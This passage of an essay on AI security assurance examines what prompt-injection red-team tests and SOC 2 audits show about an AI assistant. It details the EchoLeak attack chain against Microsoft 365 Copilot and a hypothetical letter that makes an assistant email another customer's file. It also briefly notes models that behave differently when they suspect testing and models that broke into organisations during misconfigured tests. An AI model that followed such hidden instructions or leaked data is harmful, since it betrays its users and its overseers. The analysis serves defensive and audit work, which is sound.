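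The same model can be much safer in one product than in another. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

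Opus 5 later did much better in another setting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the Opus 5 browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the pages the agent might visit, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%, but no sample can include pages that attackers haven't written yet.

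Models increasingly suspect when they are being tested, which complicates attack tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic therefore considers their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that resists an obviously artificial attack might still follow the same instruction in a convincing letter. Testers can reduce this problem by giving invented customers realistic names and histories, and by repeating attacks in production.

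Newer versions can be worse in some respects. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's November statement that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which led the company to adjust how readily they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks differ from hidden instructions, but the example is a good reason to rerun the injection tests when the developer replaces the model.

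All these figures come from a developer's or a testing firm's environment. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages don't measure how likely a break-in is at a company that uses the model. The nine successful attempts in the company's own test depended on its letters, permissions and email tool as well as the model.

### EchoLeak: four protections and one email

EchoLeak, the flaw mentioned earlier, is the best-documented case of a hidden instruction getting through a whole system. An email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Copilot is an office assistant that uses an employee's emails and files to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*, based on the researchers' account.

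The attacker needed no login and only had to send one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve that email, Copilot followed the hidden instruction and put sensitive information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically. Anything Copilot could retrieve for the employee was at risk, including their emails and the files they had permission to open. Copilot already limited each search to the employee's own permissions, as recommended earlier for the company's assistant. That limit kept the employer's other files out of reach, but an executive's mailbox alone could contain a lot of sensitive information.

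The attack had to pass several protections. Reddy and Gujral match each step to a group of controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls:

| Protection | How the attack got past it | Related federal controls |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that looked for injected instructions | The email read like a business request to a person, not like a command to an AI | Input validation, spam protection, monitoring |
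| Removal of outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link | Information flow, boundary protection |
| The need for the employee to click on something | The software loaded images automatically | Information flow, boundary protection |
| A list of websites from which the page could load content | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched the attacker's address on request | Information flow, boundary protection |

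The email also included an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen no sign of where the answer came from. Reddy and Gujral relate this step to controls on the content of audit records. They also count the retrieval as a failure of least privilege, because Copilot put an outsider's text and confidential files into the same prompt.

Three of the four protections in the table are ordinary web security, so a test of the model alone would have found only the first part of the attack. A tester would have needed the whole application, and enough time to look for a new way out each time one was blocked. An auditor could have confirmed that the link filter was on and that the list of approved websites existed, but would also have had to ask what each approved website could do to find the flaw.

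Reddy and Gujral describe Copilot's protections but not any certificates it held, so EchoLeak shouldn't serve as an example of a certified product that failed. Using it that way would require a SOC 2 report or certificate that covered Copilot itself from January to May 2025.

Microsoft made initial repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. It published the flaw on 11 June and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection took data from a live AI product. This claim is based on the researchers' demonstration, since nobody has identified a real victim.

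The repairs reportedly included removing unusual links and images from incoming outside content, and adding options to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations. Reddy and Gujral also recommend labelling outside text and telling the model not to follow any instructions inside the labels. Nasr and colleagues published their results a month later. Spotlighting, which works in much the same way, was one of the defences that failed more than 95% of the time in their tests. Limits on where data can go are likely to work better, because they still apply when the model has followed the attacker's instruction. For the company, this would mean stopping the assistant from emailing any address that isn't already in the customer's file.

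EchoLeak also had a predecessor. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product that a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A malicious email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click. Six months after the fix, Aim Security had an attack that used a similar route and needed no click. Copilot would have passed a retest that used only the 2024 attack. To have a chance of finding EchoLeak, testers would have had to keep the attack's goal and vary everything else, including the wording of the email, the form of the link and the way the data left.

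## What a successful or failed attack proves

The company had claimed that hidden instructions don't make the assistant email another customer's data to an outside address. In production, the testers' letter made it send such an email in two of ten attempts, and one is enough to refute the claim. The eight failed attempts and the 29 letters that never worked don't change that.

The emails may also refute the company's resistance claim, that a lone outsider with public tools can't extract another customer's file within four weeks. The test was too narrow to establish that claim, but one successful attack is enough to refute it. If the letter relied on the system prompt, which the outsider wouldn't have, the company could fairly object unless the testers repeat the attack without the prompt. In either case, the attack doesn't refute the control claim, because the assistant used only permissions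 that a manager had approved.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) builds on the fact that people can observe a break-in but can't observe that one will never happen. Suppose someone claims that a set of protections is sufficient, so that any system with them will avoid harm. A single successful attack on such a system refutes the claim. However many years pass without one, the claim remains unproven, because the attack may not have happened yet.

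Observation can't refute a claim that a protection is necessary, because nobody can observe that a system without the protection is secure. For example, Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe.

The successful letter shows that the assistant's protections were insufficient, but not that the company needs the particular filter that the testers recommend in their report. Herley warns that lists of measures tend to grow because new attacks can always justify adding a measure, while no observation can justify removing one.

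As a partial remedy, he proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, the company could claim that if the assistant can email only addresses already in the customer's file, no hidden instruction will deliver a phrase to any other address. If the claim is false, a tester could disprove it in an afternoon. A claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because people can always disagree about whether an attacker was motivated enough.

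A time limit also makes a security claim easier to test. "Nobody will steal a customer file before October 2027" can be checked when that date arrives, but only if the company would notice a theft, which isn't a safe assumption. When Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests, two of the organisations told Anthropic that they hadn't previously detected the activity, according to PBS. A company's statement that it has never had a breach is therefore weak evidence unless the company can show how it would have detected one.

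### What a failed test supports

If every letter had failed, the company would know that these testers, with this access and this much time, didn't reach this goal on this version of the assistant in February 2027. How much the company could infer from that about future attackers would depend on the test's scope and effort, the testers' skill and the date.

Effort is the easiest to put into numbers. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes a Swedish experiment in which students tried to break into a system. The times to a breach roughly followed an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. In that distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour stays the same however long the attackers have already tried. If the average time to a breach is *m* hours, the chance of no breach in *t* hours is

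e^(−*t*/*m*)

Suppose two testers attack the whole company for four weeks, 320 hours in all, and fail to get in. The method used for clean audit samples also works here. If *m*, the average time needed to get in, were about 107 hours, the testers would have a 5% chance of failing, so the test rules out shorter averages with 95% confidence. But with an average of 107 hours, a lone outsider of the same ability would have a 78% chance of getting in within four weeks (160 hours). To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, about 58 testers would each have to fail for four weeks.

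This is the worst case that the test can't rule out, and the most likely value is much better. The constant hourly chance of success is also a simplification. Good testers try the most promising routes first, so a month without success may be stronger evidence than the formula implies.

The testers' skill is harder to measure, but a failed attack is more informative if the same testers have succeeded elsewhere. *The HACMS program*, an article on using mathematical proof to remove exploitable bugs, gives an example from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. By 2011, John Regehr's tool Csmith, which tests compilers with randomly generated programs, had found 325 bugs in various compilers. One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central part translates correctly. Csmith found errors in the middle part of every other compiler,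 but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. The errors it found in CompCert were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the proof's assumptions about the hardware.

The failure to find errors in the central part is good evidence that there are none, because the tool had found that kind of error elsewhere, the researchers reported how much effort they spent, and there was an independent reason to expect no errors. A company can similarly check its testers by planting a few known weaknesses in the test copy. If the testers miss most of them, their failure to find other weaknesses is weak evidence that there are none.

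The date matters because systems and attackers both change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on. The company can't control some of those conditions. In December 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that, after recent advances in cryptography, US agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Testers who failed to read an encrypted backup in February would have tried only the methods they had then. A thief can keep a copy of the backup until better methods exist.

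### "The controls passed, so the system is secure"

The argument from a clean audit needs at least four premises:

1. The controls operated throughout the period.
2. Each control stops the attacks it is meant to stop.
3. Together, the controls cover every route to the attacker's goal.
4. Nothing important has changed since the audit.

An audit provides good evidence for the first premise, within the limits of its samples. Evidence for the second is mixed. For example, nobody can use a login after it has been removed, but a filter can scan every letter and still let malicious ones through.

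The third premise is the weakest. In Herley's terms, it is a claim that meeting a set of goals is sufficient, and it fails when an attacker uses a method that nobody considered when setting the goals. The company's letter was an example of such a method. Gaps in a standard can make the premise false for every organisation that follows the standard. The fourth premise becomes false as soon as the company gives the assistant a new tool.

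### "The red team failed, so the system is secure"

This argument has different premises:

1. The testers attacked the system that real attackers will face.
2. They had at least the ability, time and access of those attackers.
3. If a route had existed, they would have found it.
4. Nothing important has changed since the test.

The first premise fails if the testers attacked only the model or an unrealistic copy. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component and judging the whole organisation by the result. The second premise fails if the company hired testers only as capable as a lone hacker when its real adversary is a criminal syndicate.

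Even when both are true, the third premise usually isn't. A failed test should still change a reader's mind to some degree. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that an open route exists, and that the testers would find an existing route 60% of the time. After a failed test, the chance that a route exists is

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

A customer might think there is a 50% chance that a system has a route attackers could use, and then hire testers who fail to find one. If the testers would find an existing route 90% of the time, the chance that one exists falls to about 9%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. The customer can only guess at the initial chance and the testers' success rate, but planting weaknesses for the testers to find would at least make the guess about their success rate less arbitrary.

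### Does an attack test find only isolated bugs?

Some people object that an attack test finds only one vulnerability among many. They argue that the company can block the attack that worked, but an attacker will write another, so the fix protects the system only from the attack its testers found.

The objection holds for a company that blocks only that letter. But the letter worked because the assistant could read every customer's file and email any address. If the company removes either permission, every letter that depends on it stops working, including ones nobody has written yet. A good test report therefore explains why each attack succeeded as well as the steps involved.

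How isolated a bug is also depends on whether other people would find it. Two teams that work separately can estimate this roughly from the overlap in their findings. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 10 are probably about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 20, of which the teams have found 16. If they had only one flaw in common, the estimate would be 120, and fixing the 21 they had found would achieve little.

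The estimate of the total number of flaws depends on the teams searching independently and on all flaws being equally easy to find. Two teams using the same AI tool would probably miss many of the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

People searching independently for flaws seem to be finding the same ones more often. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will usually publish serious flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days instead of 90. The company says that as models improve, it sees more cases where others independently find the same flaws. If so, attackers are more likely to find the flaws that testers find, which makes repairing those flaws more useful and leaving them open for three months riskier.

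### Does a determined red team always win?

Skilled attackers don't always achieve a specific goal, but even if they did, the company would still learn from how much effort they needed. The Swedish researchers started from the idea that a system is more secure if it takes more effort to break into. A company breached in four hours has a different problem from one breached after 300, especially if the threat model covers only attacks of up to 160 hours.

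What a successful attack proves also depends on how it was done. An attack that needed an insider's login and a previously unknown flaw doesn't refute a claim that the system can keep amateurs out. The company's test also showed that its analysts didn't notice the attack, which would have been worth knowing even if everyone had expected the letter to work.

### Critics of AI red teaming

In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues found that red teaming practices for generative AI differed widely in their purpose, in what the testers attacked and in what happened afterwards. A year later, Majumdar and colleagues still saw no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. They say that most testing uses only English and that most AI experts overlook threats from insiders. They call red teaming performative unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes the problems in order of risk and checks that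 the fixes cause no new ones.

Much of this criticism is of badly specified tests, so the natural reply is to specify them better. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for red-team tests second for cost-effectiveness but did not place them among the ten most important priorities. For importance, they ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third and protocols for audits and assessments seventh.

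Majumdar and colleagues also argue that testing a finished product comes too late, and a better specification doesn't address that objection. If someone had asked during the design whether the assistant needed to email outside addresses, the company might never have given it that ability. The February test found the problem only after the assistant had been working with real customers' files for months.

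### What attack tests see poorly

Attack tests are a poor way to check anything an attacker wouldn't notice. Suppose a company promises to replace its encryption keys every year. A tester who fails to steal a key learns nothing about its age, and one who succeeds learns only that it works today. An auditor can look up every key's creation date in the key-management system.

Failing to find a file doesn't prove that it was deleted. Suppose a company promises to delete a former customer's file within 90 days, and its AI assistant can't find the file on day 91. The company may have deleted the file or only removed it from the search index. Copies may also remain in backups, logs or the model developer's systems. An auditor can pick several deletion requests and follow each one through every place that held a copy. A tester can still disprove the promise by finding one file that remains after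 the deadline.

Former employees' logins are also easier for an auditor to find than for attack testers. Testers might steal a backup and try to read it, but only a trial restoration will show whether the company could recover its data after an attacker deleted the originals.

An attack test in February 2027 provides almost no evidence of how secure the system was the previous May. If nobody reviewed alerts for two weeks in May, that lapse would leave nothing for testers to exploit in February. An auditor can check for gaps in the review records, though a random sample might not include those two weeks.

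Suppliers' systems are often the largest gap in an attack test, because the company can't authorise attacks on systems it doesn't control. In a notice published by California's attorney general, The Washington Post reported that intruders took data between 10 July and 22 August 2025 through a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which affected many Oracle customers. A test could have found the flaw only if it included the Oracle software and discovered something Oracle itself didn't know about. An auditor would have been no more likely to find the flaw, but could have asked which data the software held and whether it needed all of it.

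Suppliers can also expose an AI model. In April 2026, members of a private chat group gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where to find the model. According to Tech Brew (2026), Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. An attack test confined to Anthropic's own network could have found no way in while this route was open.

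### The Cathedral intrusion

In early October 2026, the startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's business systems. It submitted its findings through Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral sells offensive and defensive cyber operations to the US government, so the publicity serves its business.

Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software directly, and failed. They then used AI agents, which by Cathedral's account needed less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software from other companies. If the researchers had stopped after the direct attempts, they could truthfully have reported a failed attack. The later success doesn't show that AI agents are better than people, because the agents also attacked different software.

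The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer information, and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Inc. Russia, which summarises a Washington Post article, adds that some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said the intruders didn't reach customers' messages, the models' answers, source code or model weights.

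The two companies disagree about what the intrusion means. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious, and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

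The intrusion shows that an outsider could reach Anthropic's internal messages. It provides little evidence about whether the weights are secure, because researchers who limit their access, as Cathedral says it did, may stop long before they reach the most valuable asset, even if they could have reached it. To support a claim that Cathedral couldn't have reached the weights, someone would have to start from the systems it did reach and try to get to the weights from there.

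Anthropic's monitoring did better than the invented company's. Anthropic says it flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and cut off the access the same day. This statement doesn't specify how much of the activity the monitoring missed.

Anthropic also disconnected the affected services until the suppliers confirmed that they had closed the gaps. A supplier's confirmation is weaker evidence than a repeat of the attack. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, which sells security tests, rightly told TechRadar that the real measure is independent verification that the attack paths are closed.

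The public evidence from this case doesn't prove that certificates are worthless. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but that standard concerns the management of AI, and the intruders came in through ordinary business software. Neither TechRadar nor Inc. Russia reports which security certificates or SOC 2 reports Anthropic held in October 2026, or whether any of them covered that software. To show that an audit had failed, one would need an audit report that covered the software and reached a conclusion that the intrusion contradicted.

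### Security claims and the evidence for them

Software engineers use a document called an assurance case to connect a claim with its evidence. According to *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, a claim must be a statement that people can evaluate as true or false, and an argument explains how the evidence supports it and under what conditions. Claims can also be negative, for example that software doesn't contain a certain weakness. For the company and its assistant, the main claims and the evidence that bears on them would be:

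| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| "We reviewed access every quarter." | Records of all four reviews, the lists behind them and a sample of the removals | One missing review |
| "We encrypt all stored customer data." | The encryption settings of every store, including the search index, memory, logs and backups | One readable copy |
| "We replace encryption keys every year." | Creation dates and replacement records for all keys | One key in use for more than a year |
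| "We delete a former customer's file within 90 days." | A sample of requests, followed through every store and supplier | One copy found after the deadline |
| "We can restore customer data from backups." | A recent trial restoration, with a check that the data was complete | A failed restoration |
| "Hidden instructions don't make the assistant email another customer's data to an outside address." | Many varied attempts by testers who adapt to the defences, plus a limit on recipients that the model can't override | One unique phrase from another customer's file at an outside address |
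| "Our analysts would notice such an attack." | Secret tests in which analysts investigated the alerts in time | A successful attack that nobody investigated |
| "Our suppliers can't expose customer files." | Audit reports and attack tests from each supplier, plus a list of the data that each can read | One file taken through a supplier |
| "A lone outsider can't get a customer's file out in four weeks." | Tests of the whole organisation by people of that ability, plus audit evidence on the routes they didn't try | One success with only the outsider's knowledge, time and tools |
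| "Nobody has ever stolen a customer's file." | Complete logs, a search for signs of theft, and evidence that the company detects test attacks | One confirmed theft |

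## How auditors use the results of attack tests

The company's next SOC 2 audit covers October 2026 to September 2027, so the attack test of February 2027 falls inside the audit period. The auditor took no part in the test, but the testers' report contains better evidence about the assistant than an auditor would normally collect. The successful letter shows that a safeguard was missing or too weak, and the company's reaction shows how it handles problems. The auditor still could not conclude from this that the assistant is secure, because a SOC 2 opinion covers only the system description and the controls.

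### Does SOC 2 require a penetration test?

The SOC 2 criteria don't require a penetration test, although companies often hear that auditors demand one. Criterion CC4.1 in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) requires a company to carry out "ongoing and/or separate evaluations" to find out whether its controls exist and work. Penetration testing appears only in a point of focus under that criterion, as one example of an evaluation, alongside ISO certification and internal audits.

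CC7.1 requires a company to look for changes in its settings that create new vulnerabilities, and to find out whether newly discovered vulnerabilities affect its systems. The points of focus suggest vulnerability scans at regular intervals and after any significant change, followed by timely repairs, but they don't mention penetration tests.

This wording predates the AICPA's 2022 revision of the points of focus. EY confirms that the revision left the criteria unchanged. In the revised points of focus, the AICPA encourages companies to also consider everyday monitoring by the people who do a job and the managers who oversee them.

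A point of focus isn't a requirement, because using the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". A company can adapt a point that doesn't suit it or consider something else. According to Baker Tilly, the company and the auditor should decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. Even audit firms sometimes describe the points as requirements. For example, Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes the 2022 points as introducing "new control requirements".

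*SOC 2 Penetration Testing Requirements* (Savard, 2025) acknowledges that SOC 2 doesn't explicitly require a penetration test, but says that most auditors expect one and that a scan alone usually isn't enough. The guide's publisher, Software Secured, sells penetration tests. *SOC 2 Reports and Penetration Tests* (DeKock, 2024) also calls a test optional but highly advisable. DeKock, an accountant who specialises in SOC reports, wrote the article in partnership with Software Secured. He says customers apply much of the pressure, since a penetration test is the most common last requirement before a large customer signs. If a contract requires a test, the company has to run one regardless of the SOC 2 criteria.

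An auditor can still have good reasons to ask for a test. If the company lists an annual penetration test among its own controls, a year without one is a deviation. A vulnerability scanner looks for known weaknesses in software, so it would not have found the letter that fooled the assistant. A company that relied on scans would need another way to check its safeguards against hidden instructions, and a convincing one that involves no attacks is hard to think of. An auditor could reasonably decide that, for this assistant, the company doesn't meet CC4.1 without an attack test, even though the criterion doesn't require one by name.

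### Relying on someone else's test

Under the AICPA's attestation standards, a SOC 2 auditor needs "sufficient appropriate evidence" for an opinion. Sufficiency means the amount of evidence, and appropriateness means its quality, which *Appendix B Definitions of Terms*, part of a guide for accountants, defines as its relevance and reliability. For example, the results of 1,200 attacks on the model alone would be plenty of evidence, but not very relevant to a control on outgoing email. A one-page letter in which the testers state that they found nothing serious could be relevant, but the auditor would have little reason to rely on it.

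It also matters who hired the testers. O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements* outlines the current standard for these audits, which deals separately with the auditor's own specialists, the company's internal auditors and the reliability of information from the company. The company hired the February testers, so their report seems to count as information from the company, and the auditor should check it before relying on it.

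US rules for auditing public companies similarly distinguish between a company's specialist and one the auditor hires. A regulatory notice on GovInfo describes separate guidance on using a company's specialist as a source of evidence. For a specialist the auditor hires, *AS 1210*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires the auditor to review the specialist's report and judge whether the work provides sufficient appropriate evidence. These rules don't apply to SOC 2, but the same caution makes sense there.

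The AICPA wants to make its rules more explicit. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, which AICPA staff helped write, a February 2026 draft adds requirements for using the work of "management's specialist" and for using information that another person has reported on. A penetration test could plausibly fall under either. The draft wouldn't affect the company's 2027 audit, because its proposed start date is 15 June 2029, according to the audit firm RSM's completed copy of the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026). RSM supported the date but wanted a different name for the specialist, because management isn't always the party responsible for what the auditor examines.

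In the meantime, an auditor can check the February results by interviewing the testers without the company's managers in the room, comparing a few attempts with the assistant's logs, or watching a tester repeat the attack on the test copy. An auditor who doesn't understand prompt injection should bring in someone who does.

The auditor also needs the full report of the attack test. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns about contracts that make auditors pay a compliance platform for access to evidence, because such terms raise doubts about whether the auditor can always get enough of it. A company that provides only a summary of its attack test raises the same doubts.

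### What makes a test report usable

| What the auditor checks | What the February report should contain | What could make it less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Who hired and paid the testers, and whether they built or sold any part of the assistant | The testers also sold the company its letter filter |
| Skill | The testers' experience with AI and ordinary software, and how many planted weaknesses they found, if there were any | The testers ran a scanner and called it a penetration test |
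| Scope | The assistant, its search function, file-store account and email tool, and the upload page | The testers attacked only the company's public website |
| Version and settings | The model version, system prompt, permissions and filters, and every difference between the copy and production | The developer has since replaced the model |
| Dates | 1 to 26 February 2027 | The test took place before the audit period |
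| Attempts | 1,200 on the copy and 10 in production, with failures and the definition of success | The report lists only the attacks that worked |
| Repairs | Who fixed each problem and when, and the results of the retest | The company closed the finding without repeating the attack |

The February dates fall inside the audit period, but a Type 2 opinion covers the whole year. The auditor can use the company's change records to judge how far the results apply to the other months. If the assistant had the same model, prompt and permissions in October, the letter would presumably have worked then too. If the company connects a new tool in June, the February results are much weaker evidence about July.

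The existence of a test report proves very little. Suppose a company lists this control: "An outside firm tests our systems every year, and we fix what it finds." An auditor could look at the report's cover and date, see that the company closed every finding, and record no deviation in the SOC 2 report, even if the testers had spent only two days on the public website. EY's *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* warns that similar wording, which describes annual tests with "findings remediated", may no longer be enough. The warning is reasonable, though EY sells these audits and would gain from more detailed ones.

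Auditors also shouldn't count every finding against the company, because that would give companies a reason to hire testers who find little. They should ask more questions when a report has no findings at all.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, gives auditors more specific instructions. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, released in June 2026, accompany the group's catalogue of controls for AI systems. They are for audits of companies that build applications on AI models, like the one in this example.

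For the control on independent assessments, the guidelines advise auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. Auditors should also check whether the company's existing assurance reports, such as a SOC 2 report, included risks specific to AI. (The guidelines give the Alliance's own STAR programme as another example of such a report.)

Other parts of the guidelines cover what the testers attacked and what happened afterwards:

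- For controls on what goes into the assistant, the auditor confirms that AI red teaming takes place periodically and includes complex and multilingual attacks. The company should have used the results to improve its safeguards.
- For controls on what comes out, the tests should include attempts to make the AI take harmful actions on its own, which the guidelines call "excessive agency". The malicious letter is a good example.
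- For repairs, each finding should have a plan with an owner, a status, dates and evidence of completion. The auditor also confirms that the company verified the fix after putting it into use.

These checks are much closer to the assistant's real risks than the current SOC 2 criteria, and an auditor who followed them would be less likely to accept a test of the public website. But the steps on red teaming don't specify how many attempts to make, how capable the attacker should be or what success rate is acceptable. In the February test, only one of the 30 letters written for the assistant ever worked. If the testers had tried only five of those letters at random, they would have had at most a one in six chance of finding the problem. An auditor could still have confirmed that the testers had checked for hidden instructions and documented the results.

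The Alliance's guidelines are optional for SOC 2 auditors, but they are a useful list of questions, especially before the AICPA's proposed points of focus on AI take effect.

### Following one finding

When the testers found that a hidden instruction could make the assistant email out a customer's file, the company kept this record:

| Date in 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 February | The testers report the letter to the head of security. It worked in 9 of 30 attempts on the test copy. |
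| 23 February | The letter works in 2 of 10 attempts in production, and no alert reaches the analysts. |
| 4 March | The company stops the assistant from emailing any address that isn't in the file of the customer the employee asked about. |
| 9 March | The original letter fails in a retest, but a variant works. It makes the assistant send the other customer's file to the letter-writer's own address, which is in the letter-writer's file. |
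| 10 March | The company switches off the assistant's email tool. |
| 17 March | The company limits the assistant to the file of the customer the employee asked about, and switches email back on. |
| 19 March | The testers try the original letter and 20 variants 30 times each. None gets another customer's data out. |

The first repair did not account for the attacker also being a customer. The system would have passed a retest that used only the original letter, and an auditor who saw that result might have accepted that the company had fixed the problem.

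The auditor next has to decide what kind of failure the letter revealed. That depends on what the company had in place before the test:

| Situation before the test | What the finding shows |
|---|---|
| The company limited who the assistant could email, but an administrator had switched the limit off | A deviation |
| The company relied on a filter to stop hidden instructions, and the filter worked as described but let this letter through | A badly designed control |
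| No control limited where the assistant could send a customer's file | A missing control |
| A manager with the authority to do so had considered this risk and agreed in writing to live with it | An accepted risk |

In this case, the finding mainly shows a missing control. Managers had approved the assistant's permissions, and the analysts had no alert to investigate, so the company's existing controls had worked as described. But nothing stopped the assistant from sending one customer's file to another customer. Criterion CC6.7 requires a company to restrict the transmission of information to authorised users and processes. The company could argue that the assistant was an authorised process, but the recipient wasn't an authorised user.

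The auditor treats a missing control as a problem with design, because they have to judge whether the company's controls would together meet the criterion if they worked as described. They can't record it as a deviation, because a control that doesn't exist has no failed instances. The same finding also raises doubts about the access controls, since the assistant could read far more than it needed for each question.

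The company might claim that it had accepted the risk. Under the AICPA's points of focus on risk assessment, a company may consider whether to accept, avoid, reduce or share a risk. The auditor would look for a decision that predates the test, with reasons and the name of someone who had the authority to make it. An entry written on 24 February would show only how the company responded to the finding. Even a proper decision wouldn't be enough, because the AICPA relates the objectives of a SOC 2 audit to the company's system requirements and its commitments to customers. If the company has promised to keep each customer's file confidential, accepting the risk internally doesn't release it from that promise.

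### When the finding changes the opinion

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Can You Fail a SOC 2 Examination* lists four reasons for an auditor to modify an opinion: the company's description is materially wrong, the controls are badly designed, the controls did not operate effectively throughout the period, or the auditor cannot get enough evidence. The finding could give the auditor any of these reasons. For example, the description would be wrong if it stated that the assistant could email customers only about their own files.

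If the assistant is in the audit's scope, the lack of a suitable control is the most likely reason for a modified opinion. If the assistant had the same permissions from 1 October, the weakness lasted until 10 March, 160 of the period's 365 days. It exposed the files of all 5,000 customers, and no other control reliably stopped or detected the attack. An auditor could reasonably qualify the opinion on CC6.7 and would find it hard to justify calling the weakness immaterial. If the assistant could email only a few public brochures, the same kind of attack probably wouldn't affect the opinion.

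The company should also search its logs for every email the assistant has sent since October and check whether each recipient was entitled to the contents. If the only improper emails it finds are the testers', that is reassuring but doesn't show that the controls were adequate. If it finds a real theft, the company has a security incident to deal with as well as a design problem.

The finding may also affect the SOC 2 report from December 2026, which had an unqualified opinion. If the assistant had the same permissions in the summer of 2026, the auditor has learned a new fact about a period that report covers. Under the attestation standards, the auditor would then have to consider whether this fact might have changed the report and, if so, how to respond.

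The number of deviations in a SOC report doesn't reliably predict the auditor's opinion. Marcum's *The Evolution Of SOC Reporting* (2025) presents a CBIZ study of 193 SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports. CBIZ is an accounting firm that sells these audits. (SOC 1 reports cover controls that matter for customers' financial statements.) Auditors found at least one deviation in 54.9% of the reports but qualified only 10.9%, so at most about a fifth of the reports with deviations had a qualified opinion. Some reports had unqualified opinions despite eight to ten deviations, most of them under the same criteria or objectives. Auditors have to give reasons only when they qualify an opinion. In the company's case, a single missing control could be enough for a qualification even if the auditor recorded no deviations.

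### Why a prompt repair helps

The repair can help the company in other parts of the same audit, although it doesn't erase the 160 days. Under CC4.2, a company should report deficiencies promptly to the people responsible for correcting them. The points of focus add that managers should track whether those people fix the problems on time. The February record is direct evidence that the company did this. The testers told the head of security about the letter, the company changed the assistant, and a retest exposed the weakness in the first repair. The test therefore counts against the company's controls on outgoing data and in favour of its process for finding and fixing problems.

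The company's test plan allowed two weeks for urgent repairs, so it should have closed the weakness by 5 March, but it didn't switch off the email tool until 10 March. If the deadline is also one of the company's listed controls, the auditor would record a deviation. This would probably matter much less than the missing control, but the auditor might ask why the company left email on for 19 days after it learned of the problem.

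The auditor would also have had less reason to qualify the opinion if the company had run the test in October and closed the weakness within two weeks. Customers' files would then have been exposed for only a small part of the audit period, and the company would have had time to show that the new control worked for most of the year.

Provecore (2026), which sells penetration tests, advises companies to have no open findings rated critical or high at the time of the audit. This is sensible, but closing a finding in September doesn't change what an attacker could have done in the previous eleven months. An auditor who reads only the list of open findings would miss that earlier exposure.

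### What customers get to see

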